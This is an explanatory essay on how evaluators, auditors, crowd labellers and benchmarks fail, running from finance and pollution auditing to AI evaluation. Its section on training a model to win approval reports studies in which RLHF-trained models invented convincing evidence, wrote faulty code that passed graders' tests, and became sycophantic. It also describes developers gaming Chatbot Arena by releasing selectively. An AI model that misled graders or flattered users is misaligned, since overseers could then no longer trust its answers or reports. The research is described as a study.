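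One contested case concerned Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank. In late December 2015, Portugal's central bank moved about €2 billion of Novo Banco's bonds to the failed lender that Novo Banco had replaced, where they lost most of their value. The committee had to decide whether this was the kind of government intervention that triggers the swaps. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* reports that the committee couldn't reach the 80% threshold, so the question passed to independent senior figures from the market. If all 15 members voted, the larger side had at most 11 votes. GlobalCapital concedes that some people would have preferred to send the case to outsiders from the start.

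The industry has since considered giving outsiders a larger role. In 2024, ISDA hired the law firm Linklaters to assess the committees' function, governance and membership. According to the firm's report, ISDA (2024), it was asked not to review the substance of any decision. It therefore could not test whether the committees had ruled correctly, which would have been the best evidence of capture. BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024) reports broad market support for a separate governance body, more transparency about decisions and up to three independent members on the committees. A draft from ISDA (2025) would let a new Governance Committee amend the rules. The voting firms had previously voted on amendments themselves.

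### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the terms OpenAI published. The declaration mattered because some of Microsoft's rights under their partnership lasted only until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI vaguely, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

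A great deal of money depended on the answer. Until AGI arrived, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI could offer developers access to its models only through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft would also receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. A Yes would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. The new agreement reduced the stakes by letting Microsoft keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

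The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone. But as TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* points out, the announcement said only that a panel would verify the declaration. It didn't explain who would choose the experts, who would pay them or how many had to agree. In commercial arbitration, the standard method is for each side to pick one member and for those two to pick a third. If the AGI panel were chosen this way, the third member might end up deciding alone what "AGI" means.

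The companies had tried a more measurable definition before. The programmer Simon Willison, who has traced the history of the clause, quotes a report saying that OpenAI's documents for investors tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. An accountant could help check that, but a very profitable chatbot needn't be generally intelligent. A panel of experts could use a better definition, but they would have more to disagree about.

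By April 27, 2026, about six months after the panel's announcement, Willison was describing the AGI clause as dead. The panel apparently never had a declaration to verify.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what selection and pay do to an authority comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. An auditor who reported a violation could lose the client, so leniency paid whenever

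chance of losing the client × value of future work > chance of detection × cost of detection

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year field experiment. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the existing ones. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups were very probably due to the rules.

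Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a strict auditor could no longer lose a client to a lenient rival. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent technical staff then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings. The researchers called these repeat readings back-checks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the back-checks.

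Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Even if every violation they reported was real, they passed about 88% of the plants that should have failed (52 of every 59). Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, whereas careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions.

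Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both the old and new rules, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. That makes it hard to blame the earlier false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent people.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their pollution was lower by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest average effect, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The researchers measured emissions themselves at the end of the experiment, so this result didn't depend on the auditors' honesty. The legal limits hadn't changed, but the plants had presumably decided that cleaning up was now cheaper than being caught.

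The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it doesn't show whether random assignment would have worked without central pay, or whether either would have worked without back-checks. A government that adopted only the cheapest part might get much less than the full effect.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the most advanced AI models now face a choice like Gujarat's. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. For now, these companies mostly choose their own evaluators.

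In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model doesn't see how the company trained it or how staff use it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic accepted that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

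*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and auditing, and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An evaluator's report could then delay a product worth billions of dollars, so a lenient evaluator would become much more valuable to developers.

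*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is shaping rules to suit itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already criticized the September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Both critics distrust Anthropic's motives, but Karpf's argument supports stronger public rules and isn't an objection to outside evaluators as such.

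Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. A law could make METR's access permanent, which would address the objection about revocable authority but not the one about social ties. In a field this small, it may be hard to find people who understand the models and don't know anyone who builds them.

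METR's first results under the new access give some evidence on both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported another finding, that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either finding.

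Readers couldn't check METR's reasoning, however, and had to rely on its word. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to reveal that redactions had happened and to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent editing, because readers at least know how much of the argument is missing.

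OpenAI's version gives evaluators less access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

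As in Gujarat, an evaluator can become lenient without taking a bribe, because it wants to be invited back. Paying evaluators from a central fund would help, as would having someone other than the developer choose them. But access may matter more than money, since METR's work depends on models and documents that only the developer can provide. METR could therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if Anthropic never paid it. To copy the Gujarat reform fully, a regulator would have to guarantee access as well as payment.

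Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and few organisations can evaluate them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to rotate among them. Choosing at random among three evaluators who all know each other would reduce the developer's influence but do little about the evaluators' shared assumptions. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October wouldn't have required evaluators to hold a licence, which could enlarge the pool but could also let developers pick a lenient evaluator.

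Back-checks are also harder to do for AI than for pollution. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the risk that a model will help to build a dangerous successor. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and a regulator that punished one of them for it would encourage evaluators to copy each other.

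A partial solution is to have evaluators check narrower statements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For example, if a company claimed that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal code, a second team with the same access could inspect a random sample of the logs. That would be a real back-check, but only of what the company had chosen to claim.

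GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for escalation. Gujarat's auditors had such a route because they reported to a regulator that could punish a plant. An AI evaluator who finds something alarming but can only tell the company, or publish a redacted report months later, has much less influence over what the company does next.

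### The owner of the exam

Evaluators can also lose independence through the tests they use. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with the help of outside mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Many of the mathematicians learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

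The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* brought the arrangement to wider attention. Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, confirming that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch remained free to test any model and publish the results. It conceded that it hadn't communicated clearly enough. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said the contract had limited what Epoch could disclose, but that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

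Access was a more serious problem than the funding. A developer that has the answers can train a model on them, which would make its score meaningless. More subtly, it could test many versions of a model on the problems and release the one that happened to do best. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't use the material for training, and OpenAI said that it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to confirm that it hadn't.

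The holdout set was supposed to provide that check. A model that had memorised the problems OpenAI could see should do noticeably worse on equally difficult ones whose solutions it couldn't have seen. But the 50-problem set was unfinished when the dispute broke out. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's reported score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

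When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The result shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The released model differed from the one announced in December and used less computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had also changed. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and Epoch now discloses this alongside its results.

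### Mistakes in expert answer keys

Honest experts with no stake in a result can still get the answers wrong. On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a major update to FrontierMath that corrected errors in 42% of its problems. Some of those errors may not have changed the final answer, but where they did, a model that solved the problem correctly would have been marked wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name, covering knowledge at the limits of many academic fields. Specialists around the world contributed its 2,500 questions and the answers that serve as ground truth. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI systems for scientific research, noticed mistakes and checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions, using human experts and AI. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of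 them, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the errors partly to reviewers spending only a few minutes on each question and not having to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse also blamed the incentives, because the organisers rejected questions that the best AI models answered correctly.

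That filter can turn a small error rate into a large one. If experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answers, the other 950 are sound. The models correctly answer 90% of the sound questions, so only 95 of them remain. The models almost never give the same wrong answer as the experts, so nearly all of the 50 flawed questions remain too. About a third of the final test, roughly 50 of 145 questions, then has wrong answers, although the experts were right 95% of the time.

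In the makers' own review of a subset focused on health, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, compared with FutureHouse's 29%. The rate rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough to count against an answer, a rule Phan and colleagues considered close to FutureHouse's method. A good part of the gap therefore probably comes from how the reviewers settled disagreements. Counting every objection will reject some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Requiring several experts to agree that an answer is wrong protects correct answers, but may miss errors that are common in the field.

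Even the lower estimate affects how scores should be read. If 18% of the answers in a subject are wrong, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score 82%, and a model that scored 90% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes. This ceiling doesn't apply to the overall score, because chemistry and biology make up less than a fifth of the benchmark and the error rate may be different elsewhere. But leading models now score close enough to 82% for the mistakes to matter. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on the full test with tools.

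FutureHouse responded to its findings by releasing a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. The exam's makers later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured a score of 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. Using AI to find the errors in a test like this requires care. Removing every question on which strong models disagree with the experts would eliminate many wrong answers, but also the questions that the models can't solve, and both kinds of removal would raise scores.

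## Crowd workers and paid human graders

Experts cost too much to label the millions of items that developers use to train AI models, so many developers hire crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments. Because any one worker may be careless or misread the instructions, developers often give the same item to several people and combine their answers into one label.

### Majority voting

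The simplest way to combine answers is to take the most common one. Suppose three workers independently decide whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five workers, this rises to 94.2%.

Majority voting lowers accuracy on items that mislead most people. If each worker has a 40% chance of being right about a confusing photograph, the majority of three workers has a 35% chance.

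These figures also assume that the workers make their mistakes independently. In practice they look at the same blurred photograph and read the same unclear instructions, so they tend to go wrong together. If *r* is the correlation between any two workers' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, then:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average answer would be as precise as that of the *n* correlated ones. Three judges with *r* = 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4. Hiring more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so even a hundred would count as fewer than two.

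Correlation also makes agreement less convincing. Suppose that on 60% of photographs all three workers give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that on the rest they answer independently. This gives *r* = 0.6, and the majority is right only 84% of the time. When these workers are unanimous, they are right 85% of the time, compared with 98% for independent workers.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

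Majority voting gives a careful worker and a careless one the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each worker's reliability without any gold labels. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls this the first model of crowd workers' ability.

The algorithm describes each worker with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true label. Somebody who sorts emails might have this one:

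| True label | Answers "spam" | Answers "not spam" |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 70% | 30% |
| Not spam | 5% | 95% |

This worker misses a lot of spam but rarely flags a legitimate email. The worker is 14 times as likely to answer "spam" for a spam email as for a legitimate one, so that answer is strong evidence. "Not spam" is weaker evidence, because the worker is only about three times as likely to give that answer for a legitimate email as for spam.

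The algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess the label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and use them to estimate each worker's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to the answers that the matrices show to be informative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results barely change.

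For example, suppose spam and legitimate emails are equally common. A worker who is right 90% of the time answers "spam", and two workers who are right 60% of the time answer "not spam". The odds that the email is spam are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)² = 4 to 1, so the algorithm labels it spam despite the majority vote. The algorithm gives no weight to a worker who clicks the same button every time. If a worker has confused the two buttons, it can reverse their answers and use them.

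All this depends on two assumptions that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. Each worker must behave the same way throughout, which a tired worker may not do, and the workers' errors must be independent given the true label.

The algorithm can fail badly when most workers share a mistake. Suppose three of five workers believe that any email with a bank's logo is legitimate. The majority vote then mislabels fraudulent emails that carry a logo. In step 2, the algorithm rates the three mistaken workers as reliable and the other two as error-prone. In step 3, it gives the two correct workers less weight, which raises the probability it assigns to the wrong labels. More rounds won't fix this, because the data don't show who is right.

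Even without a shared mistake, the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where further rounds change nothing (*Online Crowdsourcing*, 2015). A different starting guess might have led to better estimates. Small amounts of data are also a problem, because a full confusion matrix for *L* labels has *L*(*L* − 1) numbers to estimate (*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, 2014). With 10 labels, that is 90 numbers, far too many to estimate for a worker who has labelled 50 items. A simpler version of the model estimates a single accuracy for each worker.

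A few gold labels can help with several of these problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the algorithm to two AI models that classified programmers' comments about their use of AI. When two labellers disagree, there is no majority to start from, so the researchers used 400 human labels to set the initial estimates. These labels don't make the two models' errors independent, and AI models often make the same mistakes.

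### Paying for honesty without a gold label

No algorithm can recover the truth from workers who click at random. A developer can catch them by mixing in items whose answers it already knows, called gold labels. Peer prediction is an alternative when nobody knows the answers. It pays people according to how well their answers predict somebody else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005, according to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014).

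Paying people only for agreeing can reward the expected answer over the true one, as UMA's voting penalties do. Suppose two doctors check the same scan for a faint shadow. A doctor who sees one thinks there is a 40% chance that the other sees it too, while a doctor who sees none puts that chance at 10%. If the clinic paid for matching answers, a doctor who saw a shadow would be more likely to be paid for reporting that there wasn't one.

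Peer prediction turns each report into a forecast. "Shadow" becomes a forecast that the other doctor has a 40% chance of reporting a shadow, and "no shadow" becomes a forecast of 10%. The payment is 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the other doctor reports a shadow and 0 otherwise. If the other doctor is honest, the expected payments are:

| | Reports "shadow" | Reports "no shadow" |
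|---|---|---|
| Sees a shadow | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sees no shadow | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Honesty pays more in both rows. But if both doctors always report "no shadow" without looking at the scan, each earns 0.99, while two honest doctors would average only 0.89. Neither can gain by reporting a shadow instead, which would pay 0.84. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because each doctor is doing what pays best given what the other does, and their answers contain no information.

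As in this example, the honest equilibrium usually doesn't pay the most, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. They proved that when there are two possible observations, a slight change to the payments can generally make the honest equilibrium pay the most. The operator still has to know the odds in advance, here the 40% and the 10%. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists this requirement among the main reasons that few people use peer prediction, and adds that participants in laboratory experiments don't always answer honestly.

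Later designs use many similar questions. One simple version pays workers based on how often their answers match on the same item, minus how often they match on different items. In the example, honest doctors would agree about the same scan 83% of the time, and their answers on two unrelated scans would match 76% of the time, so they would earn the 7-point difference. Doctors who always reported "no shadow" would match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) applies a more general form of this idea to hospitals that label medical data, paying each for the information its labels share with another hospital's.

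The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the operator to know the odds. Participants give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = log(actual share of people giving the answer / predicted share)

They also earn a separate reward for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of people answer Yes but the group had predicted 20%. Those who answered Yes each score log(1.5), or about 0.41, and those who answered No each score log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so someone who holds a view usually expects it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that they will, the information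 score is log(1), which is zero.

The method suits large surveys better than image labelling, where three workers are too few to produce meaningful percentages. It also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, and a group can be honestly mistaken. Peer prediction is also weak when workers share a shortcut. If they all paste the question into the same chatbot, the operator will pay them because their answers predict each other very well.

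### Workers who use AI

Crowd workers soon began using language models to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise texts. They recorded the workers' keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise AI-written summaries. Using both, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

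Summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and the researchers were unsure how far the result would apply to other work. In 2023, workers had much less reason to use a chatbot for a task like clicking on pedestrians in a photograph. The estimate is also a poor guide to current use, because it is more than three years old and AI models have since become far more capable at most labelling tasks.

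Even at the old rate, chatbot use would undermine majority voting. If three workers label each item and 40% of workers rely on the same chatbot, at least two of the three will use it on about 35% of items. The majority label on those items will usually be the chatbot's answer.

Whether it matters that crowd workers use chatbots to label data depends on what the labels are for. A good chatbot may identify spam more accurately than a bored worker. But a developer who buys human labels to check an AI judge could end up comparing one AI model with another, and a researcher studying what people find offensive would get a chatbot's predictions instead of people's own judgments.

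### Label errors in test sets

Even the datasets that researchers use to compare models contain labeling errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across 10 widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. Correcting or removing the errors changed the models' scores but not their rankings.

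More recent audits have found larger problems. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The audit also counted defects such as unstated assumptions, and modern tasks can involve elaborate software environments as well as a question and an answer, so this figure isn't directly comparable with earlier rates of label errors. Major issues affected 13.2% of mathematics tasks, compared with 41.5% of medical tasks and 42.2% of tasks on AI safety and alignment, which are among the areas where a mistaken score could do the most harm.

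*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. This is closer to a true error rate, and it is similar to the 18% the exam's makers found in their own review of health questions.

Errors can also spread between benchmarks, because developers often build new ones from existing ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traced errors that developers had copied unchanged. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. If strong models consistently fail a question that weak ones pass, its listed answer may be wrong. Of the items that Land's method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

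A model that often repeats the errors in a benchmark's answer key may have seen the test during training, since it is unlikely to have reached those wrong answers by reasoning.

### Training a model to win approval

In these audits, the labels were wrong before anyone tested a model on them. When developers train a model on graders' approval, the training itself can make the graders less accurate.

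The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the original model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If graders tend to approve confident answers they can't check, training rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

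*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with gold labels. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for each correct decision and $1.50 for each wrong one. In the second task, 10 students with programming experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

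In each task, the graders judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests. This imitated the graders, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

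After training, graders approved more answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly any more accurate. The false acceptance rate, which the researchers measured on questions that both versions got wrong, rose sharply:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
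| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward model, graders' overall error rate on the passages rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The graders used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch. It invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a grader wrote.

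As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled graders far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make models misleading.

The time limit probably made the effect larger. A typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes, so graders had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People with an hour might have caught many of the errors. The models were also small by today's standards. But a short time limit is realistic for cheap labelling, and a more capable model could write arguments that mislead people who have more time.

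The result also shows how the Rogan–Gladen correction can fail. Suppose that, both before and after training, half of a model's programs are correct and graders reject 10% of the correct ones. With the false acceptance rates for programs, approval would rise from about 60% to 69%. A developer who corrected the 69% using the error rates from before training would conclude that 65% of the programs were now correct. To avoid this, developers have to measure graders' errors again after each round of training.

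*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in other settings. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured, including weasel words and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression).

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines models' tendency to agree with false claims. If people prefer answers that accept their assumptions, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and further training then makes the model agree more. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a commercial example from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. If an AI judge replaces the human graders, the model can exploit different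 weaknesses, but it still has an incentive to exploit them.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects judgments from unpaid members of the public. A visitor writes a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses these votes to calculate a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their comparisons, excluding ties.

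In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of favouring a few large companies. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each receive a score that is off by about 10 points because of random variation in the votes. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

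LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this, arguing that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but selective release takes advantage of this noise.

The operators had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported that it raised the best score by about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It calculated that the bias after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes was around 11 points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 51.6%. The bias would then shrink towards zero as new people voted on the released model.

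New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding the version voters like best. The operators saw nothing wrong with the second part because it helps developers identify their best models. That defence is fair if voters prefer the most accurate and useful answers. If voters partly reward flattery or a confident tone, private testing helps developers find the model that best exploits those preferences.

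The Llama 4 release showed that the concern was practical, because the version Meta entered on the leaderboard wasn't the one it offered for download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

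The two sides also disagreed about fairness. The operators said that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site could handle. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. According to the operators, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI.

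Another complaint was that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which they could use for training. In an experiment, raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators objected that this test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how much the same training would help with human voters.

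Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. The site has done neither. Its later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately. The site marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, and it publishes a list of retired models, which the researchers had also requested.

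The site now also has a financial interest in good relations with developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the site sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, currently at a rate of $100 million a year. Like the old auditors in Gujarat, it takes money from some of the companies it assesses. The public still casts the votes, which makes favouritism harder, but the operators decide who can test what and how often each model appears.

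Small differences near the top of such a leaderboard mean little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top rankings. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed in *Leaderboard Hacking* that dishonest participants could move models many places in the rankings.

### Noise and real disagreement

Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene algorithm both treat disagreement as error. This makes sense when the question is whether an email contains a link, but two people who fully understand a joke and think carefully can still disagree about whether it is offensive.

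Asking the same workers again is one way to tell real disagreement from noise. Workers who contradict their earlier answers are probably guessing or not paying attention. If workers give the same answers after a break, with clearer instructions and more time, the disagreement is more likely to be real.

Another clue is whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority. Suppose each worker dissents on 30% of jokes. If the dissent is random, any two workers will both dissent on about 9% of jokes. If a fixed group objects to one kind of joke, two of its members will both dissent on nearly 30%. That pattern suggests a shared view, but it could also come from a shared misreading of the instructions. Asking some of them to explain their answers can help distinguish the two.

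The Dawid–Skene algorithm handles this situation badly. If seven workers find a type of joke acceptable and three find it offensive, the algorithm will treat the three as error-prone and give their answers less weight. The developer gets a confident label of "acceptable" and never learns that 30% of the workers objected. Keeping the 70–30 split as the label would preserve that information, although scoring a model against a split is harder than scoring it against a single answer.

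Disagreement about what counts as an error complicates audits too. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better reply in each pair. A statistical method flagged 450 pairs as suspicious, and an AI model judged that the human label was wrong in 191 of them. At least two of three AI models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Those 38 labels are good candidates for correction. In many of the other pairs, either choice may have been reasonable, and changing those labels would replace a person's preference with an AI model's.

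People's standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Besides choosing a winner, voters could say that both answers were bad. For 14 pairs of models that people compared often in both years, the share of "both bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher, so the change didn't come only from new people joining. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

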